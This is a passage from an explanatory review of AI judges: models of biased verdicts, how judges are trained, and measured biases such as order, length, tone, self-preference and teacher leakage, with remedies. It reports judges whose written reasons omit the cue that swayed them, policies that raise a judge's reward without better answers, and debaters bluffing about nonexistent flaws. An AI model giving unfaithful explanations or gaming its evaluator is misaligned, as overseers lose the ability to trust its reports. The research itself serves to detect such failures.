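A judge may also distort verdicts to avoid a reputation for bias. Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, argue that as an election approaches, judges who care about their reputation become milder if they are known as strict and stricter if they are known as lenient. They report evidence for this from Pennsylvania, where Huber and Gordon had found that even the most punitive judges became harsher. The two results are hard to reconcile, though the studies identified strict judges differently. Cohen and colleagues used past sentences, while Huber and Gordon inferred strictness from a judge's age, sex and experience as a prosecutor.

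Rewarding a judge for an even record can make the rulings less accurate. Suppose a judge hears 100 disputes between A and B and can always tell who is right. A is right in 70 and B in 30, so an honest judge rules for A 70 times. If the reward depends on an even record, the judge has to give B 20 of the 70 cases A should win. The record then looks fair, but accuracy has fallen from 100% to 80%, and all 20 errors go against A.

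A weaker reward for balance does damage too, once the judge is unsure. Suppose it earns 1 for each correct verdict and loses *c* for every win by which A exceeds 50. In a dispute where the judge thinks A is right with probability *p*, a verdict for A is correct with probability *p* and a verdict for B with probability 1 − *p*. Choosing B therefore costs 2*p* − 1 in expected accuracy and saves *c*. As long as A is above 50 wins, the judge gains by choosing B whenever

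*p* < (1 + *c*) / 2

With *c* = 0.2, that means every dispute in which the judge is less than 60% sure of A. A developer could easily make this mistake. If a judge often prefers the models of the company that built it, the obvious correction is to penalise it until those models win only half the time, but this makes the judge partial against them if they are better in 70 cases out of 100. Comparing error rates avoids this problem but requires ground truth.

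Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) explains how the same distortion can arise even when nobody asks for balance. An honest adviser and a decision-maker want the same thing, but the decision-maker suspects the adviser may secretly favour one option. Recommending that option makes the adviser look biased, even when the advice is sincere.

Put numbers on it, in a simplified version where the observer never learns who was right. The observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the judge always finds for A. Otherwise the judge is honest, and each side deserves to win half the time. After a verdict for A, the probability that the judge is biased rises to

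0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The observer's suspicion falls to zero after a verdict for B. An honest judge who wants the observer's trust therefore has a reason to find for B in some cases that A should win. If honest judges do this in half the cases that A should win, they find for A in only a quarter of all cases, and a verdict for A raises the suspicion to 50%. A verdict for A looks worse as honest judges avoid it more often.

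Morris's adviser wants a good reputation only so that people will believe her later. Morris shows that if later advice matters enough, her first advice conveys no information. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) takes this further with an honest mechanic who fears that replacing an engine will make him look like a dishonest one who always replaces engines. He therefore does tune-ups on cars that need new engines. Customers foresee this and stop coming to him, even though he is honest. He can avoid this if he deals with the same customer over a long period.

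These models describe people who look ahead and care what others will think. An AI judge that does neither can still learn to avoid verdicts that look suspicious if its developer penalises them without checking whether they are right.

### Two partisans instead of one investigator

The incentives discussed so far all apply to the people who decide, but Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) concerns the people who look for evidence. Courts in many countries leave that job to two parties who each want to win. The paper gives a reason this can cost less than paying one neutral investigator.

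In a basic version of the model, there may be evidence for A, for B, for both or for neither. Searching on one side takes effort *K* and turns up evidence with probability *x*. If only one side's evidence appears, the judge decides for that side. If both or neither appear, the judge leaves matters as they are. Nobody can see the effort, so pay can depend only on the decision. The basic version also assumes that nobody can hide or fake evidence.

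A neutral investigator has to search on both sides. Paying him when matters stay as they are would reward him for doing nothing, so he gets a bonus *w* only when the judge decides for A or for B. But his second search can undo his first, because evidence on both sides cancels out. If he searches on one side, he earns the bonus with probability *x*. If he searches on both, the probability is 2*x*(1 − *x*). The second search is worth his effort only if

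*w* × [2*x*(1 − *x*) − *x*] ≥ *K*, or *w* ≥ *K* / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)]

If *K* is $100 and *x* is one quarter, the bonus must be at least $800. The investigator earns it with probability 0.375, so he is paid at least $300 on average for $200 worth of effort. If *x* is one half or more, no bonus will make him search on both sides.

An alternative is to hire two advocates and pay each one only when his own side wins. If both search, each wins with probability *x*(1 − *x*), so each needs a bonus of *K* / [*x*(1 − *x*)], or about $533. The expected payment is $100 to each advocate, or $200 in all, which exactly covers their effort. Neither has a reason to stop halfway, because neither gains from leaving the other side's evidence unfound.

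This argument does not depend on human careers or feelings. Its main condition is that rewards depend on the verdict because nobody can observe effort directly, and this also holds for the debaters described earlier. Other conditions fit language models less well. In the basic model, the evidence is genuine and the judge reads it correctly, but a debater can write a convincing criticism of a flaw that does not exist. If the judge accepts it, the debater earns the bonus just as it would for real evidence.

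## How are AI judges trained, and what does each training signal reward?

The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model help only a judge who can tell real evidence from a bluff. An AI judge learns this in training, but no training signal measures good judgment directly. Developers instead reward agreement with something they can record, such as a person's choice, another model's output or an answer key.

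### Copying human choices

The simplest method is imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects cases that people have already decided, with their written reasons if possible, and trains a model to reproduce the verdicts word for word. The model scores as well for copying a reviewer's habits as for copying her insight, since both end up in the text.

More often, annotators only mark which of two answers they prefer. The developer then trains a judge to give each answer a number, with higher numbers for the preferred answers. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two such scores into the probability that an annotator picks the first answer:

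*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

Training lowers the average of −log *p* over the answers that annotators picked. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains its judge this way.

Suppose that two answers are equally good, but annotators pick the longer one 60% of the time. If the judge gives the longer answer a probability *q*, its average loss on such pairs is

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

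This loss is 0.693 at *q* = 0.5, 0.673 at *q* = 0.6 and 0.696 at *q* = 0.7. The minimum is at 0.6, where 0.6/*q* equals 0.4/(1 − *q*). A judge that answered 50% would be right about the merits but get a worse training score. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because that only makes the estimate of 60% more precise. Annotators' mistakes cancel out if they go in different directions, so the judge learns the habit that annotators share.

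Rewarding a judge for its verdicts strengthens the lean towards longer answers that it learns from annotators. If annotators pick the longer answer in 60% of similar pairs, and the judge earns 1 for matching their label and 0 otherwise, always picking the longer answer earns 0.6 on average. Picking it 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and a coin toss earns 0.5. Training therefore pushes the judge to pick the longer answer in every such pair, though annotators only mildly favour it.

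Even a small difference in a judge's scores can matter when its scores are used to train a policy. GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, rescales the rewards within each group. If a group has eight equally good answers, four long and four short, and their scores differ only because the judge prefers length, each long answer gets an advantage of +1 and each short one gets −1, whether that preference is large or tiny.

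### Learning from a stronger model

Many developers train a smaller model to copy the verdicts of a strong model, called the teacher, instead of paying for human labels. This is known as distillation. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods for cases with a known correct verdict. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the teacher's written judgments that reach the correct verdict. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the incorrect ones, and makes the correct judgment more likely relative to the incorrect one. When the correct verdict isn't known, the teacher's opinion has to serve as the label.

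A teacher model may favour its own answers. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on the teacher's verdicts picks up this bias. They trained the same small model, Mistral-7B, on verdicts and written feedback from either GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then tested it on pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had written the worse one, under instructions to go off topic, make factual errors or leave things out, and another model had written the better one.

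With GPT-4 as teacher, the judge's agreement with human verdicts on ordinary pairs rose from 57% to 70%, while its accuracy on the trap pairs fell from 32% to 18%. Testing only on ordinary pairs would have missed this decline. When the training data was limited to examples on which both teachers had chosen the same answer, making the labels identical, the judge trained with GPT-4's feedback still did worse on the trap pairs, scoring 18% against 23% for the other teacher's judge. Some of the bias therefore came from the teacher's reasons rather than its choices.

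Their remedy adds an assistant, a cheaper model without the teacher's bias toward its own answers. They first train an auxiliary model on cases where the teacher and assistant agree, and use it to discard examples in which the answer labeled better isn't clearly better. The assistant then lists the severe flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's feedback based on them. Finally, they train the judge on the cleaned examples.

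| How Mistral-7B learned to judge | Agreement with people (MT-Bench) | Accuracy on the trap pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No judge training | 57.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as teacher | 69.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4 as teacher | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as teacher | 71.5% | 36.0% |
| Remedy, GPT-3.5 Turbo as assistant | 71.5% | 39.1% |
| Remedy, Qwen2.5-7B as assistant | 71.6% | 37.3% |

The remedy more than doubles accuracy on the trap pairs, but only to 39%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the gain also seems achievable with the small Qwen model as the only teacher, which did nearly as well on both of these measures. The full procedure agreed better with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models (60.8% against 56.5%). Since GPT-4 wrote every bad answer in the trap pairs, the test can't fully separate a preference for GPT-4 from a general preference for polished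 prose, though either would put a rival with a plainer style at a disadvantage.

### When the judge has taught one of the parties

An AI judge can favor a model trained on its answers, even if the judge was never trained to judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini's, then asked both GPT-4o and Gemini to judge the two Mistral models against each other.

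Their leakage score measures how far each student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds the average of its win rates with the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and the 10-point excess is 20% of that. The final score is the mean over the two students. For GPT-4o and Gemini it was 23.6%, and it rose to 27.9% when the students were copies of a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no preference for their own students.

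The score shrank as the connection became more distant. It was still about 20% when the students learned from a model that had learned from the judge. It was 8.9% when the judge was another model in the teacher's series, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same company. The teaching method also mattered, and the score was only 5.2% when students learned through DPO from GPT-4o's and Gemini's preferences between answers.

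Hiding the students' names would not solve this. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier that the researchers trained could tell three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did differ recognisably, partly in style. In a later run with a newer Gemini model as judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

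A leakage score alone doesn't prove that either judge is wrong, because two judges with different but defensible standards might each prefer the student that learned its standards. So the researchers ran a version of the error test with human verdicts in place of ground truth. GPT-4 judged pairs in which one answer came from a related model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. It wrongly favored the related model 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favored the other one. Changing the prompt didn't help (18.3 points), but adjusting the verdicts using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

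### Paying for the right verdict

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a judge without a teacher's opinion by building pairs of answers in which one is known to be better and rewarding the judge for picking it. Whitehouse and colleagues used 22,000 such pairs for *J1*. About 5,000 came from mathematics problems, where the worse answer reached the wrong result. The other 17,000 started from real users' requests. A model wrote a distorted version of each request and answered that version, and its answer counted as the worse one because it responded to the wrong request.

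*J1*'s labels depend less on a teacher's preferences, but they cover a narrow range of faults. A judge could earn full reward on the users' requests by noticing which answer misses the point, without learning to compare two relevant answers.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) also trains judges with a reward for the outcome. Its prompt contains instructions to score each answer from 1 to 10 and, like the judging prompts described earlier, a warning against bias from the answers' order or length.

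*J1* describes training a judge with a reward that targets order bias. On pairs with a known correct answer, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model changed its verdict in 44% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Training on both orders reduced this to 37%, and rewarding the model only when its verdict was correct in both orders reduced it to 29%. The stricter reward made the judge more consistent but not noticeably more accurate, with single-order accuracy of 59.2% without it and 58.4% with it. A version that scored each answer separately avoided order bias, but it gave both answers the same score in 9% of cases.

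### Judges that fall behind

Developers build known-better pairs from the models available at the time. Singh and colleagues tested how well judges handle answers from newer models. They sorted nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. They trained three judge models with three recipes, producing nine judges for each group, and counted a verdict only if it was correct with the answers shown in both orders.

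All nine judges trained on the older group's answers did worse on the newer group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. That drop alone could mean that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. A second comparison controls for this by testing old and new judges on the same new answers. The judges trained on newer answers did better in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. They lost little on older answers, and a few improved. Continuing the old DPO judges' training on new answers roughly halved the drop for one judge and removed about three quarters of it for the other two.

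Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions absent from their training, in one case by 10 points. These results show that a judge's published accuracy goes out of date. They don't show that an ageing judge favours old models over new ones, because both answers in each pair came from the same model.

A fixed judge may stay accurate enough through a single training run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's stated probabilities differed from the policy's actual success rate by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The researchers had calibrated the judge without showing it any of this policy's answers, and the average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, and each run covered only 25,600 answers.

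### Judges that supply their own labels

A developer can keep a judge's training data current by having the model generate its own. Yuan and colleagues introduced one such method, self-rewarding training, in 2024. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them, and the developer then trains it to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. Chu and colleagues warn that this can reinforce the judge's own biases.

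In the earlier example, a judge that assigns 60% probability to the longer of two equally good answers always scores the longer one higher, so it labels the longer answer as better in 100% of these pairs. A judge trained on those labels will learn near-certainty where the original annotators had only a mild preference.

Meta-rewarding, a later method, also has the model grade its own judgments and trains it on the ones it rates highest, so judging gets its own training signal. But the same model still does the grading, so it may miss the same biases in judgments that it misses in answers.

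### Judge and policy in the same loop

Developers can instead alternate between training a judge and training a policy. The judge scores the policy's answers, the policy learns to score higher, and the judge trains again on the new answers. If the judge's own scores supply its labels, both models can drift away from accuracy. Suppose the judge slightly overrates confident claims. The policy makes more of them, the judge labels the most confident answers "better", and training on those labels makes it overrate confidence even more. Rewards rise in every round while the answers get no better, and no step checks them for accuracy.

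Preventing this requires an anchor, something the loop can't change. One option is to keep the judge fixed. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry, does this because a changing judge gives the policy a moving target and can destabilise training. However, the policy can still learn a fixed judge's weaknesses.

Chu and colleagues keep updating the judge, but they base its training labels on how each answer was produced rather than on the judge's own scores. Their system has a Challenger that generates hard tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. One type of label ranks the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer well. The other ranks an answer the system assembled from subtasks above one the Solver produced in a single attempt.

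These labels can still be wrong. When an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the same pairs, it agreed with 88% of the Solver-over-Challenger labels at first, falling to about 66% as the tasks got harder. It agreed with only 21% of the subtask labels in the first round, which means that most of them were wrong. Agreement on the subtask labels passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%.

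Even so, the system kept improving for ten rounds, while a version with a fixed judge kept pace for three and then levelled off. By the end, the system with the updated judge scored 1.7 points higher on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points higher on open-ended ones. The smaller gain is stronger evidence, because benchmarks for open-ended answers rely largely on AI judges. The researchers also stopped each run when its benchmark scores began to fall, so the benchmarks gave the training an extra outside check.

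Another common anchor is a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) tested such a penalty on a single 3-billion-parameter model that learned to write, compare and repair programs with the same trainable weights. The reward for writing programs came from unit tests, small automatic checks of whether a program works, so the model couldn't raise it by corrupting a judge.

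Over six rounds, the model's pass rate on training attempts rose from 59% to 70%. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, it scored 77.4%, down from 79.6% before training. After five rounds, it had moved about 34 times as far from the original model as a version that learned only to write programs, even though its KL penalty was stronger. The HumanEval drop was only a few problems in a single run, so the researchers put more weight on the drift. Their experiment is also a weak test of joint judging, because repair exercises counted twenty times as much as comparisons.

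A KL penalty is limited because it discourages movement in every direction, whether that movement is improvement or drift. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest giving the writer and the evaluator separate trainable weights, but they did not test this. Separate weights would stop the two tasks from interfering with each other, but a judge and a policy could still agree on the wrong standard. Preventing that takes labels or tests from outside the training loop.

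| Method | Source of the signal | What it rewards | Known risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | People's written verdicts | Reproducing the text | Copies reviewers' habits |
| Preference labels | People's choices between two answers | Predicting the choice | Learns any bias that annotators share |
| Distillation | A stronger model's verdicts and reasons | Agreeing with the teacher | Favours the teacher's answers and style |
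| Reinforcement learning on known-better pairs | How the developer built each pair | Picking the better answer | Shortcuts; lower accuracy on newer models' answers |
| Self-rewarding and meta-judging | The model's own scores | Agreeing with itself | Turns a slight lean into a strong one |
| Joint updating | Scores or labels from inside the loop | High scores for the policy, matching labels for the judge | Rising reward without better answers |

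## What do current AI judges favour besides the better case?

Biased labels and teachers can leave a trained judge with habits its developer never intended. Researchers look for these habits with variations on the swap test described earlier. They change a detail that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, and count how many verdicts change.

Some verdicts change by chance, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent every unaltered prompt twice. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when the prompt was altered, and the difference is the judge's excess. For example, a judge that changes 15 verdicts in 100 after a swap and 4 in 100 on repetition has an excess of 11. They called a judge biased on a test if its excess was reliably above 5.

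In October 2026 they ran twelve such tests on seven LLM judges, five from 2026 and two from 2024. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Most of these are language models adapted for the purpose. A typical LLM judge of 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict as a typed decision model, so replacing it with one is very tempting.

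### Order and length

Order bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its position, is the best-known bias and the one that has shrunk most. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the order of the answers in LLMBar, a benchmark with many pairs in which the worse answer looks better. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, reversed 32.0% of its verdicts, while four larger MiniMax models reversed between 11.7% and 14.7%. Across the eight judges tested, the more accurate ones reversed fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.957), though this comes from a single benchmark. The newest MiniMax model reversed the most verdicts of the four, so newer models are not always less biased.

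Lukassen and colleagues told the judge in every prompt to ignore the order. On less adversarial questions, they found an excess of at most 6 in 100 for the LLM judges of 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for the two from 2024. All eight typed decision models had an order bias, the worst with an excess of 24.

Researchers test for length bias by padding an answer with words that add nothing. Yang and colleagues report that their measure of this bias fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, whereas all five of the 2026 LLM judges they tested punished it, even when the padded answer was the better one. A human reader might also mark down padding, but in these tests the better answer lost some verdicts that it had won without padding.

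AI judges in 2026 still rank longer answers higher when nobody has padded them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for the question, the judge, the answer's position and the model that wrote it. This does not isolate the effect of length, because a longer medical answer may also be more complete. Both results most likely mean that current judges dislike obvious filler but reward extra words that look like content.

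Surface appeal can mislead a judge so badly that it does worse than chance. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) examined 64 open-weight evaluators and ran 50 of them on the part of LLMBar in which the more attractive answer is always the worse one. The verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers cancelled out order bias. Always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. The same judges reached a median of 89% on an easier set, so they were not simply bad at judging.

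### Tone, citations and other cues

Emotional tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer was rewritten this way, a typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The LLM judges of 2026 were also biased on this test. Some of the changed verdicts may have been right, because the two answers in each pair were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite can easily damage. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people judge the rewritten pairs.

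Their citation test shows why it matters which answer carries the cue. The median typed model was right in 66% of these cases without a citation. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised this to 81%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. The models distrusted the citation on either answer. An experimenter who put citations only on worse answers would have concluded that they make judges more accurate. The distrust may be sensible here, since the citations were fake and some were implausible, but only a test with real sources could settle that.

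Five of the typed models, but none of the LLM judges of 2026, were biased towards an answer that most people were said to prefer. Two of the five, Perplexity Decider and Clef, were adapted from Qwen3.8-27B, which was itself one of the LLM judges. The original had an excess of 6 in 100, and the adapted versions had 26 and 27. Adapting the model to return a probability instead of writing a verdict made the bias worse, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of omitting the explanation.

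A control can also show that a cue has less effect than it seems to. When a note gave one of the assistants an identity, such as female or refugee, the typed models changed some verdicts, but they changed about as many when the note read "software engineer". The changes were due to the presence of a note, whatever identity it named.

A bias that leaves the verdict unchanged can still affect a policy trained on a finer score, such as the judge's probability. In four of the tests, on 19–24% of the prompts, the median typed model kept its verdict but its probability moved by more than 0.10.

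### Reasons that leave out the cue

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could catch these biases by reading the judge's explanation. They gave six judges pairs of answers with a false label after each answer, such as one dating it to 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the labels, changed nothing else, and recorded how much the verdicts shifted and how often the judge's written reason mentioned the label. Each test used 100 pairs, either factual explanations from the ELI5 dataset or creative writing from LitBench.

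| Judge | Shift, factual | Reason mentions date | Shift, creative | Reason mentions date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

(The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge picked the first answer.)

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on creative writing, 71 points, and never mentioned the date. Labels that named a human, an expert or an AI model as the author also changed verdicts, and the judges mentioned the labels in their reasons at most about 2% of the time.

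For factual questions the date can be relevant, because an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, and Gemma and Qwen often gave this reason for relying on it. On creative writing they gave the date nearly as much weight but almost never mentioned it. These judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may explain themselves better. Until somebody shows that they do, an explanation that mentions no bias is poor evidence that the verdict was unbiased, and the developer has to swap the labels and count how often the verdict changes.

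### Does a judge prefer its own answer because it is better?

Self-preference is harder to isolate than the other biases because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the outside judges also ranked Opus first.

Ansari and colleagues got around this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge, with the authors' names hidden. For each answer the researchers calculated

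rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the judge that wrote it ranks it third, that judge's bias towards its own answer is +2. A good answer gets a good rank from every judge, so its quality cancels out.

All eight judges had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places. The table shows five of the judges, with two other measures for comparison. Score bias is calculated the same way, but with scores from 0 to 5 instead of ranks.

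| Judge | Rank bias | Score bias | Competing answers ranked below its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Qwen's answers were the weakest in the group, but the Qwen judges ranked them higher than any other judge did. Win rate alone would hide this, making the Qwen models look only slightly biased and Opus the most biased. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. This is possible because a strict judge can give every answer a low score.

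As with the student models described earlier, hiding the names does not remove the bias. On 200 questions that the judges ranked both ways, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt made no real difference either (1.26 places).

Like the leakage score described earlier, this measure cannot show whose standard is right. The study has no ground truth because the physicians who were to check the rankings had not finished.

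Questions with known answers allow a sharper test. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start from cases in which the judge has answered a question wrongly and must compare its answer with a better one. Earlier researchers had counted a vote for the judge's own answer as harmful self-preference. But a judge that could not solve a problem may also fail to recognise the solution, and would then vote for wrong answers whoever wrote them. So the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked again:

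self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

Both probabilities come from comparisons with the same better answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9%. The difference after subtraction was −4.7 points, so it gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher probability. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 54.1%, and the difference was 20.0 points, so it favoured itself.

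Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods was equally present when another model wrote the wrong answer. Roughly half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Most of the apparent partiality was therefore inaccuracy. The remaining self-preference was larger for instruction-following and truthfulness than for mathematics, where it averaged close to zero.

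This does not overturn the medical result, because the judges in the second study were mostly from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generation, and nobody has yet run its test on the models that ranked the medical answers. The subtraction may also remove some real bias. If a stand-in answer comes from a model closely related to the judge, any favour the judge shows to its own model family is counted as uncertainty. For questions whose true answer is unknown, the rank comparison is the better tool available, but it does not show how much of the bias is undeserved.

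### What the remedies change

Showing the judge both orders and averaging the results removes order bias, because each answer appears once in each position, but it doubles the number of judgments needed. For the typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues found that it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

Averaging over both answer orders does not remove any bias that depends on the text itself, including length bias, tone bias and self-preference, and it can let these biases decide more verdicts. Across eight benchmarks, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that averaging raised agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5%. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, it lowered agreement from 48.3% to 45.6%. Order bias had happened to shift some verdicts away from the more attractive answer, and without it length bias decided more cases.

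A second remedy adds another model to check the judge. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a detector that reads the case and the verdict, writes an analysis of whether the judge was biased, and concludes yes or no. If yes, the judge reads the analysis and decides again, and this repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit. They trained the detector on about 1,670 analyses by a stronger model, keeping only those that reached the correct conclusion.

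An 8-billion-parameter bias detector raised the accuracy of eight judges on biased cases by an average of 18.5 points across four kinds of bias. Most of the gain came from length bias, where the correct option was a bare final answer of about two tokens and the wrong one was a worked solution of about 139. Few real disputes look like this. On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72% to 91% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 20% to 92%. GPT-4o gained 7 points on cases with claimed majorities and 3 on cases with emotional tone. For order bias, accuracy hardly changed, but the share of cases the judge got right in both orders rose by 4 to 9 points.

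The researchers also tested whether the detector had merely learned that the longer answer is always wrong, using cases in which the longer answer was always right. A version trained only on yes-or-no labels got all of them wrong, while the version trained on written analyses still performed well. However, the detector works from definitions of four known biases. It offers no obvious protection against a bias nobody has described, which is the kind a policy is most likely to discover in training.

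Mukherjee and Sitaram tried to bypass the judge's verdict by using its activations, the numbers each layer of the model computes as it reads a case, before it gives a verdict. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations which answer people had preferred, and left the judge's own weights unchanged. On the adversarial cases, the probe matched human labels 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judge's verdicts.

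The shorter answer usually wins on this benchmark, so the probe might have learned only to pick the shorter answer. The researchers removed everything that length and eight other surface features could explain, then trained the probe again. It still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% with shuffled labels. So the judges' activations held information about the better answer that their verdicts did not reflect. The probe shows that this information can be extracted, but the experiments do not establish whether a judge used it, or whether it "knew" the right answer and withheld it.

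In another experiment, they found a direction in the judge's activations that represents answer length and deleted it while the judge was running. This removed the judge's bias towards long answers but did not make it more accurate, as measured by agreement with human labels.

Using a probe to read a judge's activations helps most where surface features of the answers are misleading. On RewardBench 2, where length predicts the label very well, the best probe scored 90.7%, compared with 68.4% for verdicts averaged over both answer orders. On JudgeBench, where length predicts almost nothing, the scores were 54.8% and 54.5%, and on one set of conversations the probe did worse than the averaged verdict. The probe also gave no advantage when a judge scored single answers against written criteria. To use a probe, developers need the model's weights and human labels from the same kind of task, and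 any bias in those labels passes into the probe.

Where the probe works, the gain carries over to training. A small model trained on the adversarial pairs scored 46% on held-out human labels when the judge's verdicts were used as training labels, and 79% when the probe's were used. With training labels from people, it scored 83%. The test had only 80 items.

### Questions on which people disagree

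All of these remedies are designed to reach an answer that somebody can mark as right. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions with no such answer, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. One question was whether it is better to have a large social circle than a few close friends. Where they had human votes, they generally kept only questions on which at most 70% of people agreed.

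Researchers first asked five language models the questions directly and allowed "debatable" as a reply. Then a copy of each model wrote a short argument for each side, and another copy judged the two arguments and could call a tie. The researchers alternated the order of the arguments and counted ties as neutral. On the controversial questions, the share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower than the share of neutral replies. The drop was 46 to 68 points when the judge scored each argument separately, and 35 to 75 points after a three-round debate.

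The frequency of ties depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. Averaged over all the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8–11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62–65%, whichever models were arguing. If a developer reported a draw, that result would mostly reflect the choice of judge. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

A judge can pick a winner without taking a side, however. The prompts told the judge to weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth, and one argument may well be better than the other even on a question with no answer. The transcripts suggest that judges considered reasoning and presentation. When the researchers replaced the arguments with just "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores, and neutrality became extreme.

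If a judge leans towards one side, that side will tend to win regardless of who argues for it. The researchers report that judges tended to choose "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, and the option that saves more lives in moral dilemmas. Judges also favoured vegetarianism. The researchers noticed these patterns by reading transcripts and did not measure them while controlling for the quality of the arguments. A developer could do that by having each party argue both sides, as in the stricter swap test described earlier, and checking whether "yes" and "no" win equally often.

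Equal wins would not prove that the judge had behaved well, because a judge that always declares a tie also treats both sides alike. Another standard is the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, neither a judge that always picks yes nor one that always declares a tie reflects that split. On the questions with human votes, the more decisive judges departed further from the spread of opinion. A developer can ask a judge to pick the better argument, declare a tie, or reflect what people think, and these instructions call for different verdicts on the same pair. Without an accuracy score, the developer has to choose among them before anyone can measure whether the judge is biased.

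## When does a scoring rule make the honest verdict the best one?

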